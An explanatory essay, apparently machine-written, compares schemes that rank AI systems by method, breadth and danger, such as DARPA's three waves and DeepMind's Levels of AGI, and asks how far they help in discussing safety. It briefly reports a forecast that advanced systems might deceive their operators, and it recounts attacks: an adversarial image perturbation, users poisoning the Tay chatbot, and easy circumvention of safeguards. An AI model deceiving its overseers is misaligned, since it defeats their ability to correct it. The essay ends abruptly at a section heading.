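# Classifying AI systems by capability tiers, and how far such schemes help in discussing safety

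## What a capability tier is and what it has to do

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often sort it into four tiers: algorithmic, statistical, causal and general. Tax software such as TurboTax is algorithmic because it applies rules that tax lawyers and accountants worked out from the tax code. Software that groups the photographs on a phone by face is statistical because it learned from examples, without anyone writing rules for particular faces. Everyday examples of the causal tier are harder to find, but a hypothetical one is a garage's diagnostic tool that has a model of how the engine works. It could predict that replacing a sensor would fix the fault and turn off the warning light, while taping over the light would leave the fault in place. A general system could do all of these jobs, and most other mental work, about as well as a person. Whether any existing system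 is general depends on how one defines general intelligence.

Each of the four is a capability tier, meaning one level in an ordered scheme that ranks AI systems by sophistication, skill or dangerous ability. The four-tier list seems to have no founding text or author. It amounts to a relabelled version of a scheme from DARPA, the US military's research agency, with the general tier added. In the mid-2010s John Launchbury, who directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, described three "waves" of AI in *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*: handcrafted knowledge, statistical learning and contextual adaptation. Launchbury used "contextual adaptation" to mean systems that build explanatory models of the world and reason with them. This is close to "causal", and Arati Prabhakar, DARPA's director at the time, listed automatic causal models among the third-wave technologies in *Powerful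 But Limited*.

Labels like these easily change meaning from one source to another. *Three Waves of AI* (2016), a blog post by a researcher who had heard the DARPA talk, calls the first wave "handcrafted AIs" and includes some probability-based planning systems in it, because experts still write down much of what those systems need. Two other popular lists of four have different origins and are not versions of the four-tier list. In Fortune (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee described four waves that follow the spread of AI through business, with "perception AI" third and autonomous AI last. TechTarget's *The different types of AI explained* lists reactive machines, machines with limited memory, machines with a theory of mind (able to work out what others believe and want) and self-aware machines.

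### What the tiers sort

In a rule-based system, people write the program's knowledge as explicit rules. If tax software, for example, gives a wrong answer, someone can in principle find the rule responsible and correct it. In machine learning, developers instead supply examples and a procedure for fitting a model to them, and the fitted model classifies or predicts new cases. DARPA calls this statistical learning.

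Most of the machine learning now in the news uses neural networks. A neural network consists of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. As Launchbury describes it, training starts with random weights. The training program runs an example through the layers, compares the answer with the right one, and adjusts the weights to bring the answer a little closer. It repeats this with other examples, 50,000 or 100,000 times. In an image network, the first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. No person wrote those features in, so there is no written rule to look up when the network errs. Training compute is the amount of calculation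 used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, at first mainly by predicting what comes next. Developers then train it further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers or on mathematics problems with checkable solutions. The model is usually one part of a larger product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other components. Anyone assigning a tier has to decide whether to classify the model or the whole system.

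An AI agent is a model that developers have given tools, memory and a goal, and allowed to work through many steps with little or no supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly defines an agent as an AI that plans, adapts as it goes and acts on its environment, for example by creating files or delegating tasks to other agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that the word has no widely accepted definition, and uses five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. Autonomy here means how far a system acts without a person deciding or approving each step. A system can have more or less of each component, so the category "agent" has no sharp boundary, unlike a capability tier.

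A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks, which lets people compare systems by score. The score depends partly on the harness, the software around a model that determines what it can remember and which tools it can use during the test. High scores can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in practice, and one cause is that test questions end up in the training data.

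### Kinds, ranks and quantities

Collier, LaPorte and Seawright (2012), in *Putting Typologies to Work*, define typologies as "organized systems of types". Some textbooks use the word more narrowly. LibreTexts' *Typologies* reserves it for unordered categories that combine two or more features, as in a political typology of newspapers. Dividing AI systems into tiers involves a stronger claim than a typology in this narrow sense, because tiers are ordered.

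The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave a precise way to tell such claims apart by asking how much one can change the numbers on a scale without losing information.

- With unordered kinds, any labels will do so long as they differ. Two footballers can swap shirt numbers and the numbers still identify them. Stevens called this a nominal scale.
- With ranks, one may replace each number *x* by *f*(*x*), where *f* is any function that always increases. Tiers 1, 2, 3 and 4 could just as well be 1, 2, 3 and 400. This is an ordinal scale.
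- With measured quantities the freedom nearly disappears. Temperature in Celsius allows only changes of the form *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, which is how one converts it to Fahrenheit; equal differences stay equal. Length allows only *ax*, a change of unit, and so preserves ratios as well. Stevens called these interval and ratio scales.

So knowing that tier 3 is above tier 2 doesn't tell us how far above it is. The usual illustration is the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by hardness. Equal intervals between its numbers have no empirical meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes. Topaz, corundum and diamond rank 8, 9 and 10, while *Abstracting Some Aspects* (2014) gives their measured hardness as 200, 400 and 1,500. The step from 8 to 9 adds 200 units and the step from 9 to 10 adds 1,100, a difference that can't be worked out from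 the ranks.

The same holds for AI. The tiers alone don't show whether a system that has moved from tier 1 to tier 2 is halfway to tier 3, or whether tier 4 is twice as dangerous as tier 2. Averaging tiers can also mislead. Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal and warned that means computed on such scales are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, though he conceded that averaging often gives fruitful results.

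Defining the tiers with numbers does not change this. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises Levels of AGI, a Google DeepMind scheme whose upper levels require a system to match the 50th, 90th or 99th percentile of skilled adults, or to outperform everyone. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at about human level or better.) A percentile gives the share of people a system outperforms, but not by how much it outperforms them.

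Some figures about AI, such as training compute, are quantities in the full sense, since twice the compute means twice as many operations. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. Doubling makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as the hours a task takes a skilled person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a score that is harder to classify. It compares systems with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, including reasoning and memory, and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. The 30-point gap is a quantity only if a point in memory is worth the same as a point in reasoning, which someone has to decide.

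So a number is not automatically better than a tier. Collier and colleagues defend types against critics who find them primitive, and note that quantitative scales rest on assumptions the data may not support. Counting also depends on categories. Computing a benchmark score requires first deciding what qualifies as a solved task, just as counting the voters in a district requires first deciding who is a voter.

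Collier and colleagues also describe the partial order, which falls between unordered kinds and full ranks. In a partial order, some types stand above others, but some pairs have no order. AI systems may well be ordered this way. Launchbury rates first-wave systems as better than second-wave systems at logical reasoning but worse at perceiving and learning. Tax software and a face recogniser then have no obvious order until someone chooses which ability matters.

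### What the schemes rank by

Schemes that look alike can rank quite different things, and most of them fall into four groups.

Some schemes rank systems by how they work, including DARPA's waves and a hierarchy in Communications of the ACM. The ACM hierarchy orders machines by what they can learn, starting at level 0 with basic automation, such as an FM radio that locks on to a station but learns nothing from doing so. Warren Powell's list in Princeton University's *The 7 levels of AI* runs from rules that users specify, through statistical estimation, to optimisation. It puts large language models at level 4 and deterministic optimisation, which is decades older, at level 5. That order is reasonable for a list about how machines make decisions, but it would be confusing as a ranking of how impressive they are.

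Other schemes rank systems by how broadly and how well they perform, regardless of how they work internally. Levels of AGI separates the two. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Levels of AGI defines performance as the depth of a system's abilities compared with human level on a given task, and generality as the range of tasks on which the system reaches a set standard. A chess program can perform very well with almost no generality. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on that scheme with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

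A third group ranks systems by the harm they could do. AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise particular safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and such frameworks typically take this if-then form.

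The remaining schemes rank systems by how people use them. The levels of driving automation, on which Google DeepMind modelled its own levels, describe how the driving is divided between the car and the person at the wheel. Some laws treat the same software more strictly when an employer uses it to screen job applicants than when a shop uses it to suggest shoes.

| Scheme | Ranks by | Rungs |
|---|---|---|
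| Four-tier list | How a system works, and at the top its breadth | Algorithmic, statistical, causal, general |
| DARPA's three waves | How a system works | Handcrafted knowledge, statistical learning, contextual adaptation |
| Powell's seven levels | Method | From rules through machine learning to optimisation |
| Four types in TechTarget | Memory and awareness | Reactive, limited memory, theory of mind, self-aware |
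| Levels of AGI | Performance and generality | Emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso, superhuman |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Likeness to a well-educated adult in ten areas | None; a percentage |
| Company thresholds | Dangerous ability | Levels tied to safeguards |
| Driving automation | Division of work between car and driver | From no automation to full automation |
| Legal categories | Mostly use, sometimes training compute | Differ from law to law |

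One system can occupy very different places in this table. A large language model counts as statistical learning by its method and as fairly general by its performance. It may or may not have crossed a company's threshold for help with weapons, and its legal category can depend on who the customer is. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that three well-known definitions of AGI, based on performance, likeness to human cognition and speed of learning new skills, measure "three quantities" rather than giving three estimates of one. The four-tier list mixes different measures, naming its lower three tiers for how a system works and its top tier for what a system can do. A system built purely by statistical learning could therefore apparently qualify for both the second tier and the fourth.

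### Four tests

How useful a scheme is depends on what people use it for. For it to help in discussing AI safety, four things would have to be true.

1. The tiers mark real differences. Systems in neighbouring tiers should differ in some way that an investigator could find without knowing the labels. Mohs's minerals pass, since the harder one scratches the softer. The causal tier would fail if ordinary statistical learning turned out to produce everything that the tier is supposed to add.

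2. Different people place the same system in the same tier. If two competent assessors look at the same evidence and one answers "statistical" while the other answers "general", the tier reveals more about the assessors than about the system.

3. The tier predicts something about harm. Knowing it should improve a guess about what could go wrong. Agreement alone cannot secure this: everyone could agree on a ranking of programs by length, and it would be a poor guide to danger. Harm also depends on propensity, what a system tends to do as distinct from what it is able to do, and on who uses the system and for what.

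4. People act better for using it. A regulator, a company or a voter should make better decisions with the scheme than without it. A crude line can pass this test if it gets precautions in place early, and an accurate one can fail it if people stop paying attention to every system that falls just below.

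## Sorting systems by how they work

The lower three tiers of the four-tier list come from DARPA's three waves, which sort AI systems by the method behind them. Launchbury began talking about the waves in 2015, according to *John Launchbury*, a page from Galois, the software company he founded. He wanted a framework for the new burst of machine learning and a way to put his office's research programmes in context. The scheme's origin in research management helps explain why it includes a third wave that was mostly still to be built.

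### Four abilities

Prabhakar's slides define intelligence as an ability to process information, and artificial intelligence as a programmed ability to do so. The ability has four parts: perceiving rich and subtle information, learning within an environment, abstracting to create new meanings, and reasoning in order to plan and decide. The definition does not require consciousness or resemblance to people. Tax software therefore counts as intelligent to some degree, and the remaining question is which of the four parts it has.

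In his talk for DARPA, Launchbury rates each wave on the same four abilities. One of these is abstracting, which here means applying knowledge gained at one level or in one field to another.

| Wave | Perceiving | Learning | Abstracting | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted knowledge | Very little | None | None | Strong, within a narrow subject |
| Statistical learning | Strong | Strong | Nothing new | Minimal |
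| Contextual adaptation (planned) | In terms of a model of the world | Builds the model over time | Perhaps some | Uses the model to decide |

These are one expert's judgments and are not based on any test. The second row describes the image and speech systems of the mid-2010s. Language models use the same basic method and now write software, which takes a fair amount of planning, so "minimal" no longer fits every system built with statistical learning. The third row lists hoped-for abilities, and it looks better than the other two because DARPA specified it as the remedy for their failings.

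### The cases behind the ratings

Launchbury's main example of the first wave failing is DARPA's challenge to build self-driving cars that could cover about 150 miles of desert tracks in California and Nevada. In 2004 no car got further than eight miles. According to Prabhakar, the cars followed their satellite-navigation waypoints very accurately, but they missed obstacles or detected ones that weren't there. A dark shape ahead, for example, might be a shadow or a rock. In 2005 five cars finished. Prabhakar attributes this to a probabilistic algorithm that took in large amounts of sensor data, learned the terrain and mapped the best surface to drive on.

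The race is good evidence that handwritten rules work badly in natural scenes, since nobody can list in advance all the ways a rock may look. But it isn't a controlled comparison, because the teams also had another year to work on everything else in their cars.

Launchbury uses geometry to explain both the success and the failures of the second wave. He treats each photograph as a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel. Photographs of one face form a clump, and photographs of another face form a second clump, which may be interleaved with the first like a pair of spirals. Each layer of a neural network stretches and squashes the space a little, until a simple boundary can separate the clumps. The network can then use this boundary to tell the two faces apart, but it has nothing that amounts to a description of a face.

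Launchbury's examples show three different things going wrong with systems of this kind.

- An image-captioning system that usually did well produced "A young boy is holding a baseball bat" for a picture that no person would describe that way.
- A recognition system correctly identified a panda. An engineer then worked backwards through the network's calculations, designed a faint distortion and added it to the picture. People could see no difference, but the system now classified the panda as a gibbon, with 99% certainty.
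- Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that went on learning from its conversations on Twitter. People deliberately sent it offensive messages, it began to produce offensive messages of its own, and Microsoft took it down after 24 hours.

The first is a freak error, the second is an attack, and the third is a system that changed after its release. Launchbury calls the second wave "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable".

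The third wave was supposed to improve on the second wave by explaining its results and learning from very few examples. When a second-wave classifier labels a picture as a cat, it could at best show that "cat" had the highest probability, whereas a third-wave system would point to the ears, paws and fur. A second-wave system also needs 50,000 or 100,000 samples to read handwriting well. Launchbury describes an alternative that starts with a model of how a hand moves when it forms each numeral. The system compares a new squiggle with the movements that make a four and a nine, and may need only one or two examples of each.

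### From a talk to a research budget

In September 2018 DARPA backed the third wave with AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion. DARPA (2018) justified the campaign on the grounds that second-wave systems needed large amounts of good training data, did not adapt to changing conditions, offered few performance guarantees and could not explain their results.

Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, took the argument to a Senate subcommittee in March 2019. In *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Highnam (2019) said that both existing waves demanded too much human labour, because experts have to write the rules for the first and people have to collect, label and vet the data for the second. Highnam added that research around the world concentrated on the second wave, while the United States was also pursuing the third. The testimony did include one way to measure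 progress. A programme on common sense would compare machines with milestones from child psychology at three levels: forming expectations, learning from experience and solving problems.

Seven weeks later Highnam was more candid with reporters. The waves had by then acquired the short names Describe, Recognize and Explain, but Highnam said "we don't know what the third wave is going to look like yet", according to a transcript from the Defense Writers Group (2019). This lends weight to a complaint in Conscious Entities' *Third Wave AI?*, a sceptical blog post about the 2018 announcement, which calls the framework "a bit of a rhetorical trick" because it leaves out the dead ends and slumps in the history of AI. The framework makes a third wave seem inevitable, so people ask only when it will come and who will build it, even though giving a future wave a number is no evidence that it will arrive.

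The Pentagon's own introduction to AI, *Understanding AI Technology* (Allen, 2020), mostly leaves out the third wave, contextual adaptation. Allen wrote it for officers and managers who had to make decisions about AI without a technical background, and Launchbury reviewed a draft. In the main text, Allen credits DARPA with two categories, handcrafted knowledge and machine learning, and argues that a manager mostly needs to know which of them a product uses. That makes sense for a buyer, since there were no third-wave products on the market.

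DARPA has since marked AI Next as complete. Its successor, AI Forward, began with two workshops in summer 2023 and focuses on trustworthiness, although DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* still refers to pushing beyond second-wave techniques. Launchbury discussed the waves again in a 2023 talk, after the release of ChatGPT. Galois presented the talk as a way to understand language models. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) still placed the field, including language models, in the second wave.

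### How a method tells an inspector what to check

The best reason to sort systems by method is that the method suggests how a system will fail and how to check it. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) contrasts symbolic AI, the tradition behind rule-based systems, which aims for precise justification by rules, with machine learning, which uses past data to predict the most likely answer. People can inspect a justification line by line, but they have to check a prediction against what actually happens.

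For important rule-based software, engineers can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, including inputs nobody has tried. Allen counts aircraft autopilots and missile guidance among handcrafted systems and describes such control systems as extremely reliable. However, a proof does not show that the specification is correct or complete. Tax software can provably follow its rules and still give wrong results if the accountants misread the tax code, and a proof about the software in the 2004 desert cars would not have helped the cars recognize rocks.

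A learned model has no such list of rules, so the usual check is to run it on fresh examples and count the errors. If a system errs on a fraction *p* of cases, its chance of getting all *n* independent cases right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 3/*n*, that chance is about 5%. So after 3,000 flawless trials, an inspector can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The same confidence in a rate below 1 in a million takes about three million flawless trials.

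Even that holds only if the system is used on cases like those in the test. Allen's example is a satellite-image classifier that learned to recognise vehicles in desert pictures. Its buyers should assume it will do worse when the same vehicles are in grassland or snow. An attacker deliberately violates this condition by searching for the rare picture that the system gets wrong, as the engineer did with the panda. And if a system keeps learning after the test, as Tay did, the results apply only to an earlier version.

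All this made DARPA officials cautious about using AI where safety was at stake. Highnam told the Senate that the failure modes of AI technologies were "poorly understood", and told reporters that using second-wave technology in a safety-critical situation "on its own isn't there yet". One remedy under study was a system that tracks the conditions it was trained for and gives a warning when it leaves them. Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, was similarly cautious about language models in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). He thought they could help with paperwork, but that this was a long way from making or even recommending a life-or-death decision, partly because users could get round their safeguards so easily.

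A rough split between rules and learning tells an inspector something about harm that a ranking by cleverness would leave out. But it's a loose guide, because methods within one wave differ a lot and the available checks change over time. Decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, are a form of machine learning, and Allen rates them as highly explainable; neural networks are the main source of difficulty with explanation. In 2020 Allen wrote that formal verification was not yet available for machine learning. By 2024 Turek described a DARPA programme that had applied formal methods to certain classes of learned systems and had tested one of them, a system for avoiding other aircraft, in a real plane. An inspector who still relied on the 2020 rule would have missed this useful kind of evidence.

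The third wave was meant to let inspectors also check a system by asking for its reasons. Language models have made this look less promising. They readily produce explanations, but Allen, who interviewed Turek for CSIS, pointed out that the explanation often bears no resemblance to what caused the answer. A language model that can process images might well answer Launchbury's cat question the way he wanted, mentioning ears and fur, even if those features had no effect on its decision. Turek added that people also make up explanations after the fact. A fluent but false explanation can be worse than none if it stops an inspector from looking further.

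### What the new labels changed

The labels "algorithmic, statistical and causal" for the three waves don't come from any single document, but each word has a visible source. DARPA itself uses "statistical". A study for the European Parliament by EPRS (2020) shows how first-wave systems could come to be called "algorithmic". It describes them as systems in which experts write precise rule-based procedures, "known as 'algorithms'", for a computer to follow step by step.

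"Algorithmic" is a poor label for one tier because learned systems use algorithms too. The procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights is an algorithm, and the same EPRS study elsewhere refers to "complex data-driven algorithms" that make decisions about individuals. A reader who hears that a hospital uses "algorithmic" AI can't tell whether a person wrote its rules, which is the one fact the label is supposed to convey.

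The change from "contextual adaptation" to "causal" matters more. DARPA's third wave did include causal models. Prabhakar's slides mention a project to uncover causal relationships among millions of scientific observations, and one early result was a web of influences drawn automatically from 1,000 research papers. But Prabhakar's third-wave technologies also included explainable AI, continuous learning and a closer partnership between people and machines.

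People who promote causal AI often say it has some of these other traits. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* presents causal AI as a path to explanation, since a causal model can address questions such as what would have happened if a patient had never smoked. A specialist in causal AI, interviewed in Semafor's *The next artificial intelligence frontier*, said such models may sometimes need as few as 20 data points, or none.

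The reason given for that small number is that a person can then check the model, or build it from knowledge of how the machine works. A model built this way gets its knowledge from an expert, as tax software does. Launchbury's third-wave systems were supposed to work out the structure of their models themselves over time. A causal model that an engineer draws by hand would therefore qualify for the "causal" tier even though it relies on the first wave's method. Under the new label, a system also no longer has to explain its decisions to a user or keep learning. Whether causal reasoning is a separate step above statistics depends on the mathematics of causation.

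Other writers have taken the third wave in different directions.

- Sheth and Thirunarayan (2021), in *The Duality of Data and Knowledge Across the Three Waves of AI*, read it as neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned networks with explicitly written knowledge.
- *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) treats its aims as the requirements for AGI, so that the third wave already does the work of the "general" tier.
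- *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) dates the third wave from the 2010s and defines it by deep learning, big data and computing power, with large language models as the leading example.

The last of these contradicts DARPA's usage. "ChatGPT is third-wave AI" is true under one numbering and false under the other, although nobody disagrees about how ChatGPT works. Anyone who uses a wave number when discussing safety would do better to name the method too.

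### Powell's seven levels

Unlike the waves, Powell's list for Princeton University separates systems that fit a function to training data (levels 2 to 4, from basic statistics to large language models) from systems that optimise (levels 5 and 6). In optimisation, a person writes down a measure of success and a model of the problem, such as an airline's aircraft, crews and airports, and an algorithm searches for the best decision. Level 5 covers problems with no uncertainty, and level 6 covers sequences of decisions in which new information arrives between decisions. Because the search needs no training data, Powell argues that it can do better than any human example.

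Treating optimisers as a separate category helps someone checking a system, because an optimiser can fail by finding an excellent solution to a badly stated problem. The stated goal therefore needs as much scrutiny as the data or the rules. DARPA's scheme does not separate out that kind of failure.

Powell's top level shows how unstable such a list can be. Until March 2026, level 7 stood for creativity, reasoning and judgment, which Powell considered beyond any computer. Powell then redefined it as language models combined with optimisation, so "level 7" went from impossible to buildable without any change in the technology. Powell also holds that language models cannot make decisions and that their only danger is misinformation. That may be fair for a model that only writes text for people to read, but it doesn't apply to one whose output goes straight to a computer as commands.

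### Placing four systems

Placing real systems in a scheme based on methods is a simple way to test it. Here are four, each divided into the parts people wrote and the parts that came from training.

| System | Written by people | Learned from data or practice | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax software | Rules from the tax code | Nothing essential | First |
| Face recogniser | A few settings, such as how close a match must be | The network that compares faces | Second |
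| AlphaGo | The rules of Go and a method for searching through moves | Networks that suggest moves and judge positions | First and second |
| Language-model agent that writes and runs code | The harness, the tools and the limits on what it may do | The language model | First and second, perhaps more |

The first two are easy, since they are the standard examples of their waves.

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is harder to classify. Prabhakar lists it under the second wave, that of statistical systems, and its networks did learn, partly by playing against themselves. But it chose its moves by combining those networks with a human-programmed search through possible continuations. Search is a large part of why Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, counts as first wave. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* puts "sophisticated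 logic and search algorithms" in that wave and lists Deep Blue among the wave's most visible successes. Powell avoids the difficulty by placing Go programs at level 6, two levels above large language models, because they solve a sequence of decisions.

The coding agent mixes the tiers more thoroughly. Suppose a user asks it to work out the tax on 400 invoices. The language model, a product of statistical learning, writes a short program. Wolfram's *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025) notes that a language model doesn't run code internally and has to call an outside tool, which here runs the program exactly as written. The program applies explicit rules to the invoices, much as tax software does, but no person wrote those rules. The definition of a rule-based system assumes human authors, so even this part of the agent doesn't quite fit the first tier.

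If the program crashes, the agent may change one line, run the program again and see whether the fault has gone. This makes the agent look much like the garage tool that could predict the effect of replacing a sensor. It is hard to tell from the outside, or from the method alone, whether the agent has a causal model or only a habit that works.

DARPA's own leaders have classified a simpler system in different ways. At the 2019 meeting with reporters, the director, Steven Walker, described a prosthetic arm that lets a veteran feel a cup as an application of "first wave AI". A few minutes later, Highnam cited the same line of work as an application of the second wave, because the link between nerves and arm is machine-learned and needs constant recalibration. Walker may have misspoken. Still, someone relying on his label would have looked for rules to inspect, while someone relying on Highnam's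 would have asked how often the arm needs retuning.

Defenders of the waves can reasonably reply that the waves classify methods, which engineers were always expected to combine. Launchbury ended his talk by calling for the first two waves to be combined. Allen told managers that a product usually contains several elements and that they should question each one separately. DARPA has also funded combinations. Its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme, which had a budget of $19 million in the 2025 fiscal year according to Forecast International, explores whether joining the two methods can produce systems that cope with unfamiliar situations and provide evidence that they deserve trust. Turek expected a similar combination in a contest to find and repair software flaws, where language models might work alongside older symbolic tools.

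On this reply, the waves can still describe a system's parts, but it is unclear what counts as a third-wave system. If combining the first two waves were enough, AlphaGo would have been a third-wave system in 2016, and Prabhakar put it in the second. *Concepts is All You Need* (2023) argues that the third wave is "not just a mashup" of the others and requires its own design, modelled on the structure of a human-level mind. On that view, the coding agent is still a second-wave system with some first-wave tools attached, however well it performs.

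Labeling each part of a system separately also shows which safety check suits it. A reviewer can read the agent's tax program line by line, because it follows written rules, and test the language model on thousands of new tasks, because it learned its behavior. Neither check would catch the agent running a correct program on the wrong year's invoices.

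## Sorting systems by breadth and skill

An older scheme ranks AI systems by what they can do, regardless of their methods. It has three levels. Narrow AI handles one task or a family of related tasks, such as playing chess or recognising faces. AGI comes next, followed by superintelligence, which greatly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are both narrow systems in this scheme, although DARPA's waves put them in different categories.

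The middle term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), causes most of the problems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* reports that Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper and that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. There is a large gap between narrow AI and AGI. ChatGPT fell into it on its release in 2022, because a chatbot that writes decent essays on almost any subject but gets sums wrong is too broad to be narrow AI and too unreliable to be AGI.

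Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* gives two more reasons why "human level" makes a poor dividing line. People differ enormously at any given mental task, so there is no single human level. Abilities that go together in people also may not go together in machines, so a system can be far better than people at some tasks and still worse at others. The essay places two categories below "full" AGI: "human-competitive" systems, which do a broad range of tasks about as well as a typical professional, and "expert-competitive" ones. Full AGI must match or beat top experts at essentially everything, a standard that no single person meets. *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) instead divides AGI itself into embryonic, superhuman and ultimate levels.

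### Levels of AGI

The best-known attempt to fill the gap is Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), which reviews nine existing definitions of AGI and draws six principles from them.

- Judge a system by its abilities and ignore its inner processes. It need not think like a person or be conscious.
- Consider both generality and performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGIs because they could do so many things. Morris and colleagues replied that a model also has to do those things reliably.
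- Count mental tasks and leave out physical ones. The mental tasks should include learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help.
- Judge what a system could do, even if the law or public opinion keeps anyone from using it that way.
- Test it on tasks that people value in real life, even where those are harder to score automatically.
- Describe the whole path to AGI as well as its end.

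The result is a grid. Its rows give performance, its two columns give generality, and the examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs online |
| 1. Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
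| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, detectors of abusive comments | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" until 2025, and many summaries still use that name. A level 5 system in the general column would be a superintelligence.

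The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at writing English, for example, a system has to do at least as well as half of the adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple code but still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI overall.

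A few placements are odd. A calculator, for example, beats everyone at arithmetic but stays at level 0 because it doesn't count as AI. The scheme is supposed to classify systems only by their abilities, yet this placement depends on what kind of thing a calculator is. The two columns, narrow and general, are also coarse, since a system that can do fifty unrelated tasks has to go in one or the other. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* offers a scale with several levels of generality instead.

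A system's level describes what it can do when prompted well. Morris and colleagues, for example, rated DALL-E 2 Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw. They thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that brought out its best work.

### The case for the levels

Morris and colleagues hope that shared levels will help people compare models, write rules and anticipate risks. The case for comparison is strong, because in 2023 one person could claim that AGI had arrived and another that it was decades away without either noticing that they meant different things. In the grid's terms, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing Emerging AGI. Legg's definition, a machine that can do the mental tasks people typically do, fits Competent AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically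 valuable work, which is closer to Exceptional AGI. Once people know which level they mean, they can check whether they disagree about a given system.

Morris and colleagues also forecast what may go wrong at different levels. Below Expert AGI, they expect most harm to come from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose. An Expert AGI would probably make fewer plain mistakes but could put many people out of work. They expect extreme risks mainly at the top two levels, where a system might deceive its operators to reach a badly specified goal. Risk also depends on how much autonomy people give a system, which they rate on a separate scale.

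These forecasts are informed guesses, and Morris and colleagues ask for a fuller analysis. They also point out that a system with strong chemical engineering skills and weak ethical reasoning could be dangerous. A system's level doesn't always reveal this danger, because two systems can be on the same level when only one of them has that combination.

### How many tasks are "most tasks"?

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and how many of them count as "most". In one place they would accept a system that passes a majority of some future benchmark, but in another they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%. The choice can greatly affect how a system with uneven abilities is classified.

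Suppose a hypothetical system is tested on ten tasks. It scores at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on six of them and at the 30th percentile on the other four. If the rule requires *k* tasks, the system's *k*th-best score determines its level.

| Meaning of "most" | Tasks required | Deciding score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 6 | 99th percentile | 4, Exceptional AGI |
| At least two-thirds | 7 | 30th percentile | 1, Emerging AGI |
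| At least 90% | 9 | 30th percentile | 1, Emerging AGI |

The system drops three levels when the requirement goes from six tasks to seven, although the system hasn't changed. No value of *k* makes it Competent or Expert. The scheme doesn't use averages, and percentiles are only ranks, so the ten percentiles' average of 71.4 doesn't make the system Competent.

The choice of tasks has a similar effect. Suppose the testers split each of the four weak tasks into two, and the system again scores at the 30th percentile on all eight. It is then strong on six of 14 tasks, or 43%, so it is rated Emerging AGI even under the majority rule.

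Either label could mislead someone making a decision about safety. A hospital might leave an "Exceptional AGI" unsupervised even though the system is bad at knowing when to ask for help. A security agency might ignore an "Emerging AGI" that is good at breaking into computer networks. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish the mixture of levels in a model's documentation. They also raise the possibility of making some tasks, such as learning new skills, compulsory. Both would probably help more than defining "most" exactly, because they show where a system is weak.

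### A score out of 100

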